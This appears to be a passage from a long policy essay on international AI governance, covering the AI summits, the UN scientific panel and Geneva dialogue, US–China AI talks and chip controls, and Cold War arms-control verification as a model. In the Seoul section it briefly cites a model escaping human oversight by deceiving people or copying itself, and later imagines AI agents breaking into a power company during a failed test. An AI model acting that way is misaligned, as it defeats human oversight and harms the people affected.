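Britain's Conservative government hosted the first summit, at Bletchley Park. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, particularly through cyberattacks and biotechnology. The signatories resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop their own policies, which could differ from country to country. They set no deadline and did not require models to pass any test.

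A smaller group went a little further on the second day. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries, the EU and a group of AI companies that recognised the importance of governments and developers working together. The United States was among them. China had agreed that frontier AI was dangerous, but it was not in the group that planned to address the danger.

The Bletchley summit had two practical results. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led an international report on the science of AI risk, and Britain set up an AI Safety Institute to test models, according to a ministerial statement to the UK Parliament. Other countries, including the United States, Japan and Singapore, created their own institutes.

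In Seoul, leaders of ten countries and the EU signed a declaration, and ministers from a larger group signed a statement the next day. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces both. The ministers made the most specific promise of the summit series, which was to identify the point at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards. Their "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the next summit in France. Their examples were a model that could meaningfully help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, and one that could escape human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) reports that China attended the ministers' meeting but did not join the agreement.

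In parallel, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a model's risks unmanageable. The UK government pointed out that they came from China and the Middle East as well as the United States and Europe. Several of them had published safety frameworks by the time of the Paris summit. The governments announced no common thresholds there, so the companies' promise had more visible results, though nobody could enforce either promise.

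### The refusals in Paris

France and India co-chaired the third summit in February 2025, three weeks after Trump returned to office. Its statement called for AI that is sustainable "for people and the planet". The United States and Britain were not among the statement's 63 signatories, according to Climate Action's *Leaders from government, business and international organisations*.

Vice President J.D. Vance gave the American reasons in a speech to the summit. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry as it was taking off, objected to European rules on American technology companies, and wanted less talk of safety and more of opportunity. The British government objected for different reasons, complaining that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not do enough to address the harder questions of national security.

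Critics suspected that Britain made its decision to please Trump, which its government denied. Labour had replaced the Conservatives in July 2024, but the new government's complaint about national security was close to the Conservatives' concerns at Bletchley, so the change of party is a poor explanation for the decision.

### New Delhi

The United States came back for the fourth summit. The declaration published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) is mostly about spreading AI through cheaper access, training, scientific cooperation and energy efficiency. Participants "take note of" several initiatives, such as a shared library of tools for trustworthy AI. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk", although one section discusses security. Israel, Iran, Russia and Ukraine all endorsed it, an indication of how little it required of participants.

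Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that many had hoped the meeting would give middle powers a credible way to shape AI, and that some left with mixed feelings. The summit did better on investment than on commitments. Ministers in Seoul had promised less than two years earlier to define severe risks, but the New Delhi text does not include that promise.

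### The value of an American signature

President Biden's administration signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and Seoul, but Trump's refused to sign the one in Paris. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* finds the later American endorsement in New Delhi noteworthy for that reason. But Trump's officials had not changed their position much. The New Delhi text respects "national sovereignty", promotes adoption of AI and creates no regulator, so they could endorse it without contradicting what they had said in Paris.

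A change of party had altered what the United States would sign. Rachel Myrick's British survey would suggest that this gives other governments reason to trust its signature less. It is harder to establish whether they did trust it less after Paris, partly because the Bletchley and Seoul declarations contained no firm obligations for Trump to break.

An undemanding declaration is weak evidence of a country's intentions whoever is president. In the invented example of two countries deciding whether to race, each had to be about 67 per cent sure that the other would hold back. Suppose one of them starts out 60 per cent sure. It thinks a rival that plans to hold back would sign a vague text 95 per cent of the time, while a rival that plans to race would sign it 90 per cent of the time. When the rival signs, confidence should rise to

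(0.6 × 0.95) ÷ (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.9) = 0.57 ÷ 0.93, or about 61 per cent.

A signature on an undemanding text doesn't raise confidence in a rival's intentions enough to stop the race. If the text required a substantial sacrifice, so that a rival planning to race would sign only 30 per cent of the time, a signature would raise confidence that the rival isn't planning to race to 0.57 ÷ 0.69, or about 83 per cent. The summits attracted more countries as their texts required less, and each signature became less informative.

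### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

Summit hosts choose their guests, while all 193 members of the UN General Assembly have a vote. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed by consensus to create a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance (United Nations, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*), and the United States did not force a vote.

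When the General Assembly appointed the members of its 40-member scientific panel on AI on 12 February 2026, the American representative called the panel and the dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". The vote was 117 to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in opposition, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026). Ukraine abstained because it objected to an expert nominated by Russia. American allies in Europe and Asia voted with Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026).

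Trump was president for both decisions, so a change of party cannot explain why American opposition hardened between them. The panel also had very little power for the United States to object to, since its job is to review existing research and publish an annual report. Bengio co-chairs it with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa. The panel warned in its preliminary first report that safeguards could not keep pace with AI's capabilities (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)).

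The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 countries, and produced no rules. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes general calls for cooperation, narrower digital divides and a move from abstract ethics to practice. Komaitis (2026) found in *The Internet Had a North Star* that the United States and China attended but were reluctant to make commitments alongside everyone else.

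Other governments disagreed about what AI governance is for. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by three legal scholars, compares the statements that delegations submitted. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI grounded in international human rights law. The Group of 77 and China, a bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Japan or Türkiye. Delegations offered little on where governments might deal with AI as a threat to peace and security. The only recurring theme was access to the technology.

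A consultation before the meeting found a similar difference. Of the groups that made written submissions, only governments gave top priority to capacity-building, which means helping countries develop the skills and institutions to use AI. Most other groups put safety first, according to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026). This difference matters to whether the UN will restrain frontier AI, because governments hold the votes there.

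The Security Council, which can pass resolutions that bind every UN member, held a briefing on AI in September 2026. A briefing creates no duties, and the United States and China can each veto a resolution. No country has a veto in the General Assembly, but its resolutions on AI are only recommendations. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the Assembly's president, Annalena Baerbock, told an audience in Geneva that finding agreement among 193 countries was "almost impossible". The dialogue is due to meet again in New York in May 2027.

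### Distrust between allies, and between rich and poor countries

Europe and the United States agreed on much of the Seoul text but have since disagreed over who may regulate American companies. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever it is based. Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce severe risks and report serious incidents, and the law allows fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. Most of these developers are American. Vance said in Paris that the United States would not accept foreign governments increasing pressure on its technology firms, and Trump later threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

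Europeans regard their AI rules as ordinary regulation of their own market, similar to what California requires of the same companies. Trump's officials think the rules penalise American companies for their success, and note that Europe has few frontier developers of its own. The rules would apply equally to a European company that built a model of the same size, though the American suspicion is understandable. The dispute makes a shared safety regime harder to negotiate because each side has reason to doubt that the other would apply it fairly.

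Poorer countries worry instead about being denied access to AI. At the Paris summit the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, warned of a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots". A government without a frontier developer gets little immediate benefit from rules on testing frontier models, and it may suspect that richer countries will use safety as a reason to withhold the technology. Biden's administration gave that suspicion some support in January 2025 with its "diffusion" rule, which limited exports of advanced chips to most countries, including friendly ones such as India. Trump's administration repealed the rule within months. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, told his hosts that the rule had placed them in "a supposed second tier".

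Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, offered access to American AI as an alternative to global governance. He announced government finance to help developing countries buy American AI, support for their own technology companies, and a volunteer corps to help install the systems. The offer is attractive to a country that puts capacity-building first. It also makes the buyer depend on American goodwill, and the short life of the diffusion rule shows that export policy can change quickly.

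Technical standards cause less public argument but may matter as much. A standard can define how to test a model or how AI agents identify themselves to each other, and companies that already work that way do not have to change. Kratsios announced an American initiative for industry-led standards on agents. China's president, Xi Jinping, called for shared technical standards at a Shanghai conference in July 2026. Philippe Metzger, who heads one of the main international standards bodies, told Stokel-Walker that consensus had become much harder to reach.

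### China's proposed organisation

China has supported the UN bodies while proposing a new one. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China hoped to base in Shanghai. President Xi Jinping promoted the idea that November to leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) forum. The proposal emphasised development and wider access to AI, which the Group of 77 had been asking for at the UN.

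Representatives of more than 30 countries, including Russia, South Africa and Germany, attended a discussion of the plan in Shanghai, though attendance does not imply support, especially in Germany's case. Three days before Li's speech, the White House had already instructed officials in its AI Action Plan to counter Chinese influence in international bodies. In February 2026, the EU and a group of partners that included Australia, Canada and South Korea publicly welcomed the UN panel and stressed its scientific independence. A government that shares this concern would find it hard to join an organisation based in Shanghai unless China gave up much of its control over it.

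China's proposals may appeal to developing countries, but they are harder to test. China can offer to share technology and write common standards without opening its most capable models to foreign inspectors. It could also sign the summit texts in Paris and New Delhi without allowing such inspections.

### The American case against global rules

Kratsios put the American position most fully in New Delhi, where he said that the United States "totally" rejected global governance of AI. He described international efforts as "either purely symbolic or a sacrifice of national self-determination". He argued that governance had to be local because countries have different needs, and that rules aimed at speculative risks protect large incumbents and shut out developing countries. He cited nuclear power as a warning, describing it as a useful technology that fear had held back for decades.

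The complaint about symbolism is strong because, after four summits, no government had accepted a duty that another could check. Trump has also said that worldwide governance could hold the United States back in its race with China, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *'US opposes globalist regulation of AI'* (2026). Signing a rule would be a mistake if it bound democracies with a free press and independent courts while a rival could ignore it in secret.

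This does not justify refusing every global rule, however. Declarations are vague largely because governments, including the American one, will not sign anything firmer. The worry about cheating applies to restraints on development, not to a panel that summarises research. Sovereignty is also better protected than Kratsios suggested, because a General Assembly resolution cannot override American law and the Senate can refuse a treaty.

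Other countries can make the sovereignty argument too. In the same speech, Kratsios said that over three-quarters of the billion people using the leading American AI platforms live outside the United States. If one of those systems fails dangerously, these users will suffer from decisions their governments had no part in. Kratsios answered that other countries could run American technology on infrastructure they control. That may protect their data, but it would not protect them from someone else's model being used in a cyberattack or to make a biological weapon.

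Trump repeated the refusal in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November 2026, when he told APEC leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI." SI is his abbreviation for superintelligence. He added that the United States would not allow it to happen. He called the technology "almost completely good" but said its "bad elements" needed very careful management, according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026).

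At the Shenzhen meeting, Xi called for the United States and China to coordinate on keeping AI under human control. China's foreign ministry said Trump also called for cooperation on "super intelligence", but its account described no agreed mechanism (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). That call is compatible with Trump's rejection of global AI rules, since a president can oppose a global regulator and still make a deal with the one rival he thinks matters.

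## The United States and China

American and Chinese companies build almost all of the most capable AI models, so an agreement between their governments would achieve most of what a global one could. Officials from the two countries have discussed AI since 2024, under American presidents of both parties. They have agreed to keep talking and to set up a way to warn each other about serious incidents, but neither government has accepted a limit on the models its companies may build.

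### From Geneva to Beijing

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold government talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their access to technology. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round had taken place when Biden left office eight months later.

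In Peru on 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their accounts of the meeting. Neither country gave up much by promising this, since neither was known to be planning to let software launch missiles. Nobody outside either military can check whether it keeps the promise. Donald Trump had won the presidential election 11 days earlier, so Biden had about nine weeks left in office.

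Formal talks resumed only in the second year of Trump's term. When he visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) found that the summit produced few major new deals and did not change the strategic competition between the two countries. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) described the planned meeting as the first US–China dialogue on AI under Trump.

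Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held the dialogue as part of their eighth round of trade negotiations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, led it. An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai contrasts this with the Geneva talks, which diplomats and science officials had handled, and points out that the trade teams meet often and have a stable relationship.

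However, trade negotiators are used to exchanging concessions, so under this arrangement a safety measure that would benefit both sides could have to wait for a deal on tariffs. The AI talks could also easily collapse if the trade truce does.

### Two texts from one summit

After Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September 2026, each government published its own list of results. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's list, and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the White House fact sheet.

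| | White House | Beijing |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incidents | A communication channel for SI incidents | A communication channel for AI incidents |
| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | Not mentioned |

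The texts match on almost everything except the name. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and calls all AI "super intelligence". China's foreign ministry would only say that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*. This looks like a courtesy to Trump, but the wording could cause trouble if anyone tries to write detailed rules, because researchers normally use "superintelligence" much more narrowly. A channel limited to superintelligence in their sense would cover very few incidents, if any.

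More seriously, neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reports that American negotiators had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

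The attack on Hugging Face in July shows why a channel could be useful. Suppose hundreds of AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power company during a test that went wrong. Chinese officials would see a large, coordinated attack from the United States and have no quick way to tell whether the US government had ordered it. An early message saying the attack was an accident, with details Chinese engineers could check, might prevent retaliation.

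Crisis communication works only if the other side answers and believes the message. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon that had crossed its territory, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two militaries now talk more. They held crisis communication talks in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), and had agreed in September to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

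Trump did not want the dialogue to lead to restrictions. Before the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* reports that Xi publicly called for keeping AI under human control. This is vague enough to be compatible with leaving AI alone, but Xi did not say he wanted that. Michael Kratsios warned that the dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

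### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

On 10 November Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They would also discuss how to keep human judgement in command, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Sharing test methods would have been the first technical cooperation on frontier AI to come out of these talks between the two governments.

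Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

China's account is more general. Global Times (2026), citing Xinhua, reports that Xi said the two countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (Centrum.cz) notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned no specific limits on military systems. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement released after the talks included the military agreement.

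The military understanding therefore rests on Bessent's word. It covers much more than the nuclear promise of 2024, but the evidence for it is weaker, since both governments reported the 2024 promise. Xi may have agreed but preferred not to publicise a limit on his own forces. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies can. The public record also leaves open the possibility that Bessent read too much into a general remark about human control.

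Bessent also described the agreement in two ways. In one version, humans must be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which could include each shot by an automatic missile defence system. In the other, no major operation may start without a human, which would let software choose every target once a general had approved the campaign. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

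It is unclear whether the separate AI exchange promised for November took place. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, said the two sides had confirmed a date of 27 November. On 24 November, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system, which is close to what Bessent had promised on 10 November.

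Trump and Xi may meet again at the G20 summit of large economies in Miami on 14 and 15 December. Trump told Fox News that Xi would attend, according to Vesti.ru's *Трамп*. RMF24's *Nie chcieliśmy spotkania z Putinem. Czy pojawi się na szczycie G20?* reports a vaguer comment to journalists that China would be represented in some way. The two presidents would probably talk mainly about tariffs, because the trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. The United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI, and Patrick (2026), in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’*, reported in July that the United States had cut back the summit's agenda. Any result on AI would probably have to come from the presidents' meeting.

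Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge" (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Wu Xinbo of Fudan University took Trump's conduct there as a sign that losing the midterms had not changed his approach to China. That reassurance lasts only until Trump's term ends, and the next president could easily drop an unwritten promise.

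### Chips, copying, spies and Taiwan

The most persistent dispute is over chips. In October 2022 the Biden administration banned sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and later tightened the rules. Trump partly reversed this in December 2025 by allowing the American company Nvidia to sell China its H200, a powerful but no longer leading chip, in return for 25 per cent of the revenue. In November 2026 the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence.

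On 16 November, three days before the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department limited Chinese companies' rental of chips in foreign data centres. Until then, a Chinese company could get around a ban on importing chips by renting them abroad and sending its work over the internet. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, but the meeting went ahead.

The two governments explain these controls very differently. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay ahead because that is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he says attackers are using for hacking. In its editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), the state-run newspaper China Daily complains that Washington promotes cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China, and asks it not to politicise technology. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) claimed that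 the Trump administration had asked for talks because it feared losing the race.

China Daily is right that the two policies are in tension, though they do not contradict each other. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated arms limits while each denied the other its military technology. But a Chinese official could reasonably ask what China would gain from a safety agreement if the controls stayed in place regardless.

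American companies also accuse Chinese developers of copying their models through distillation, training one model on the answers of another. In February 2026 Anthropic said that the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller ones, so the complaint is about whose model was used and how the companies got access to it. The evidence comes from Anthropic, which is an interested party. If the accusation is right, restraint by an American developer could also slow its Chinese competitors, because they would be learning from a weaker model.

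The strength of the evidence varies widely between espionage cases. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI chips and data centres. Nobody has shown that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, passed anything to China. He resigned in November after the New York Times reported an affair with a businesswoman whom US security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Nvidia's board had said it had no reason to think that secrets were compromised, and China's foreign ministry called the spying claims a smear. Bessent said the subject did not come up when Trump met Xi.

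Taiwan connects the chip dispute to the risk of war. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced chips, including Nvidia's, and China claims the island as its territory. In Shenzhen, Xi urged Washington to do the right thing on Taiwan and avoid major disruptions to US-China relations. Trump said the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. A government that thinks war over Taiwan is possible will be reluctant to give up AI that could help its armed forces, whatever it thinks of AI's risks.

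These disputes have not stopped the two governments from meeting or announcing a channel for warnings, but they are a bigger obstacle to technical cooperation. To compare tests for whether a model can help make a biological weapon, each side has to reveal something about what it looks for and what it has found. Officials who suspect the other side of stealing technology will share as little of that as they can.

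### How each US party uses the race

Members of both parties in Congress say that the United States is in a race with China, but they want different things from it. Roll Call's *Winning the AI ‘arms race’ holds appeal for both parties* gives several examples. Brett Guthrie, a Republican, spoke of an AI arms race while his committee considered letting the president waive environmental rules for mineral refineries. Andy Barr, also a Republican, wanted more coal power for data centres. The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan argued that companies needed freedom from "bureaucratic red tape" to keep the lead.

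Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, agreed that the United States must lead and accused Trump of throwing its advantage away. He said the administration had used export controls as "a bargaining chip in tariff negotiations". Meeks and many Republicans, including the committee's chair, Brian Mast, wanted to restrict sales of the most advanced chips to China.

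Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition with China is real but that politicians use it to "unlock" policies that ought to be judged on their own merits, such as preemption of state AI laws. Even Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, worried that the phrase "we've got to win the AI race with China" had become commonplace and was no substitute for a strategy.

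On chips, unlike on safety rules, the two parties have voted together for specific restrictions:

| Measure | What it would do | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| GAIN AI Act | Make chip companies offer advanced chips to American buyers before selling them to China | Passed the Senate inside the defence bill, 77–20, October 2025 |
| Remote Access Security Act | Extend export controls to chips rented over the internet | Passed the House, 369–22, January 2026 |
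| AI OVERWATCH Act | Let Congress block individual chip sales, as it can with arms sales | Approved by a House committee, 42–2, January 2026 |
| Chip location bill | Require certain chips to have a way of verifying where they are | Approved by a House committee, 2026 |

The Senate vote is the weakest evidence of the four, because senators were voting on the whole defence bill. But 94 per cent of the House members who voted on the remote access measure supported it. This consensus between the parties is firmer than any agreement between them on testing models.

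Agreement on China has been less durable than the votes suggest. Nvidia and the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act, and negotiators left it out of the final defence bill in December 2025. Within days Trump announced that he would allow H200 sales to China. The defence act he signed that month did include limits on American investment in Chinese AI and chips. In November 2026 Bessent opposed new legislation on chip sales, arguing that the rules already existed and that the Commerce Department was neglecting them, according to a headline carried with 張's *貝森特：中美元首達共識 凡涉AI技術軍事決策須有人類參與*. Supporters of chip limits may try the defence bill again, but the 2025 attempt shows that negotiators can drop a popular provision from the final text.

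This consensus could make an agreement with China harder. China has complained mainly about technology restrictions in every round of talks, so easing chip restrictions is the most obvious concession Washington could offer. A president can now ease some of them by changing a rule. If something like the AI OVERWATCH Act became law, Congress could block chip sales to China, and members of both parties would have a reason to. A deal that offered chips in return for limits on dangerous models could fail even if most members liked the limits.

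The controls arguably also help, because they slow China down, which gives American companies more room to be careful, and because a government can't bargain with a restriction it has already given up. Meeks complained partly that Trump had traded the concession for too little, help on tariffs. A Democrat who supports the controls as leverage could accept trading them for a good safety agreement, but one who has campaigned on denying China every chip would find that much harder to explain.

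Voters may allow politicians more flexibility than the speeches suggest. In a 2025 RAND survey cited by Roll Call, 37 per cent of respondents rated American leadership in AI as "critical", though others may have thought it important but not critical. In an NBC News poll in early 2026, 33 per cent said that neither party would handle AI well, while 20 per cent preferred the Republicans and 19 per cent the Democrats. Neither party seems to have persuaded many people that it would beat China in AI.

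### Whether China would slow down too

Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a halt to AI development, saying the United States would lose its lead. That would happen only if Chinese companies were close enough to catch up during a pause and China were unwilling to slow down too.

Bessent thinks China is probably "many years behind" in making its own chips, but the gap between the two countries' models is much smaller. The research group Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. On that estimate, the United States could lose its lead if it paused for a year and China kept going. A single delay of 60 to 90 days, like the one Dario Amodei suggested, would not erase that lead, but the delays would add up if companies had to wait before every new generation of models.

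There is little evidence on whether China would reciprocate a binding US limit on frontier AI, because the United States has never imposed one. The nearest cases come from trade. In September 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms it had already blacklisted. In October, China announced broad controls on rare earths, metals that chip and weapons makers need. After Trump and Xi met at the end of that month, each side suspended its new measure for a year.

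China matched American restraint in that case, but under conditions that favoured reciprocity. Each government had something to withdraw, could see at once whether the other had done so, and could retaliate within days. It would be harder to check whether a government had kept a promise not to train a certain kind of model.

Unilateral concessions have had less effect. After Trump allowed sales of the H200, Beijing kept pursuing its own chips. Bessent reported "a paucity of orders" and attributed it to China's effort to build a domestic industry. Chinese officials may have wanted self-sufficiency all along, or they may have learned from several changes in American policy that Washington could soon cut off a supply it now permits. Either way, relaxing a sales rule differs from restraining AI development, so the episode is weak evidence of how China would react to an American pause.

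China has also regulated AI without waiting for the United States. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a government security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public. Much of the assessment concerns political content rather than catastrophic risk, and it does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Still, the requirement weakens the claim that Beijing will let its companies do whatever helps them win. Chinese models kept improving under pre-release checks stricter than any the US government has imposed.

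Specialists on China disagree about what the country is racing towards. Some emphasise applications, which fits the government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025. The plan set targets for spreading AI through the economy, including 70 per cent adoption of AI agents and devices by 2027, but no date for building superintelligence. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University have argued that China is seriously pursuing general intelligence, partly by research routes that Americans overlook. Statements by company leaders support this second view. DeepSeek's founder has named AGI as his goal, and Alibaba's chief executive said in 2025 that his company was aiming for superintelligence. The government's plans and the companies' ambitions can both be real, and the important question for an agreement is whether Beijing would stop a company that got close to either goal.

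Analysts disagree about whether Chinese officials take extreme risks from AI seriously. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment argued in 2024 that concern was growing quickly among China's scientists and policy advisers. A sceptic can reply that talking about safety is an easy way to ask for fewer American restrictions. Xi Jinping's calls for human control of AI are consistent with both views, because he has not yet had to give anything up for them.

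The disagreement over export controls matters most for bargaining. Stephan Lang, a former US diplomat now at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Roll Call that some people want to prevent China from developing advanced technology, while others want it to depend on American products. Chinese commentators argue that the controls achieve neither aim and speed up China's self-sufficiency. If they are right, American chips will be worth less to China each year, and Washington would get more for them in an agreement signed soon than in a later one. If Bessent is right that China is many years behind, the United States can wait for better terms, and it can also be more careful with its own models than the race argument implies.

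## Agreements between states that do not trust each other

Neither Washington nor Beijing can currently check whether the other is holding back on AI. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same difficulty with nuclear missiles, yet they signed several agreements while preparing for war with each other. Their record suggests that low trust makes agreements harder to reach and easier to abandon, but does not rule them out.

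### How the INF Treaty worked

Ronald Reagan and Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987. It banned all US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, whether nuclear or conventional, as the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance* explains. Soviet negotiators had walked out of the talks only four years earlier.

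The Federation of American Scientists describes how the United States and the Soviet Union checked each other's compliance with the INF Treaty. Each gave the other a list of its missiles, launchers and support equipment, with their locations. In July and August 1988, inspectors visited the listed sites to compare the lists with what was there. They then watched the other side burn, blow up, crush or cut up its missiles. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994) records that 1,846 Soviet missiles and 846 American ones had been destroyed by May 1991.

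Inspectors could also return at short notice, up to 20 times a year for the first three years, 15 times a year for the next five and ten times a year for the last five. By June 1994 each side had made 105 of these visits, the most the treaty allowed over six years (3 × 20 + 3 × 15). Both were therefore still using their full quota after the Cold War had ended.

Up to 30 American inspectors lived outside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia and checked vehicles leaving its gates. Soviet inspectors did the same at Magna, Utah. Votkinsk had assembled the banned SS-20 and still made a permitted missile with a similar-looking stage, so satellite pictures alone could not have shown which missile was leaving the factory.

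Each side could still hide a good deal. Inspectors could visit only sites that were, or had once been, on the lists. American negotiators had wanted the right to search anywhere but dropped the demand, partly because they did not want Soviet inspectors in American defence plants. The treaty also let both countries keep the warheads from the destroyed missiles, and it did not cover missiles launched from ships or aircraft.

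Some missiles did escape the count. The Soviet Union declared and destroyed 239 SS-23s, but in 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had others, which Moscow had supplied before the treaty. Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria had some too.

These gaps were tolerable because a few hidden missiles would have made little difference to countries that each had thousands of other warheads. A complete ban also made cheating easier to prove, since a single banned missile seen anywhere was a violation. To aid satellite monitoring, the two sides agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, and the inspection rules included opening the roofs of some missile shelters, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*.

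Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended on schedule in 2001, although its ban on missiles continued. NTI, a research organisation on nuclear risks, reports that the United States complained of Russian violations from at least 2013. The main complaint was about a ground-launched cruise missile, which Russia said was legal. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Longer inspections might not have saved it, because inspectors never had the right to visit undeclared sites.

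### The end of New START

Barack Obama and Russia's president, Dmitry Medvedev, signed New START in 2010. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The Los Angeles Times article *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026) reports that inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed.

In February 2023 Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in the New START treaty, saying he could not let Americans inspect nuclear sites while Washington and its allies sought Russia's defeat in Ukraine. Russia also stopped the required exchanges of data, but both sides said they were keeping to the treaty's limits, according to Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026).

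The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Putin had offered to observe its limits for another year if the United States did the same, but Donald Trump wanted a new treaty that included China. China refused, and Russia argued that Britain and France should then be included too. The day after the treaty expired, the Kremlin said that both sides saw a need for talks as soon as possible (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Six months later, the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026) quoted a source saying that there was no dialogue.

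If both governments were telling the truth, they kept to the limits for almost six years after inspections stopped. Each side could still do some checking by satellite, which can count missile silos and bombers but not the warheads inside a missile. The two governments let the treaty lapse mainly because they disagreed about which weapons and countries a new one should cover.

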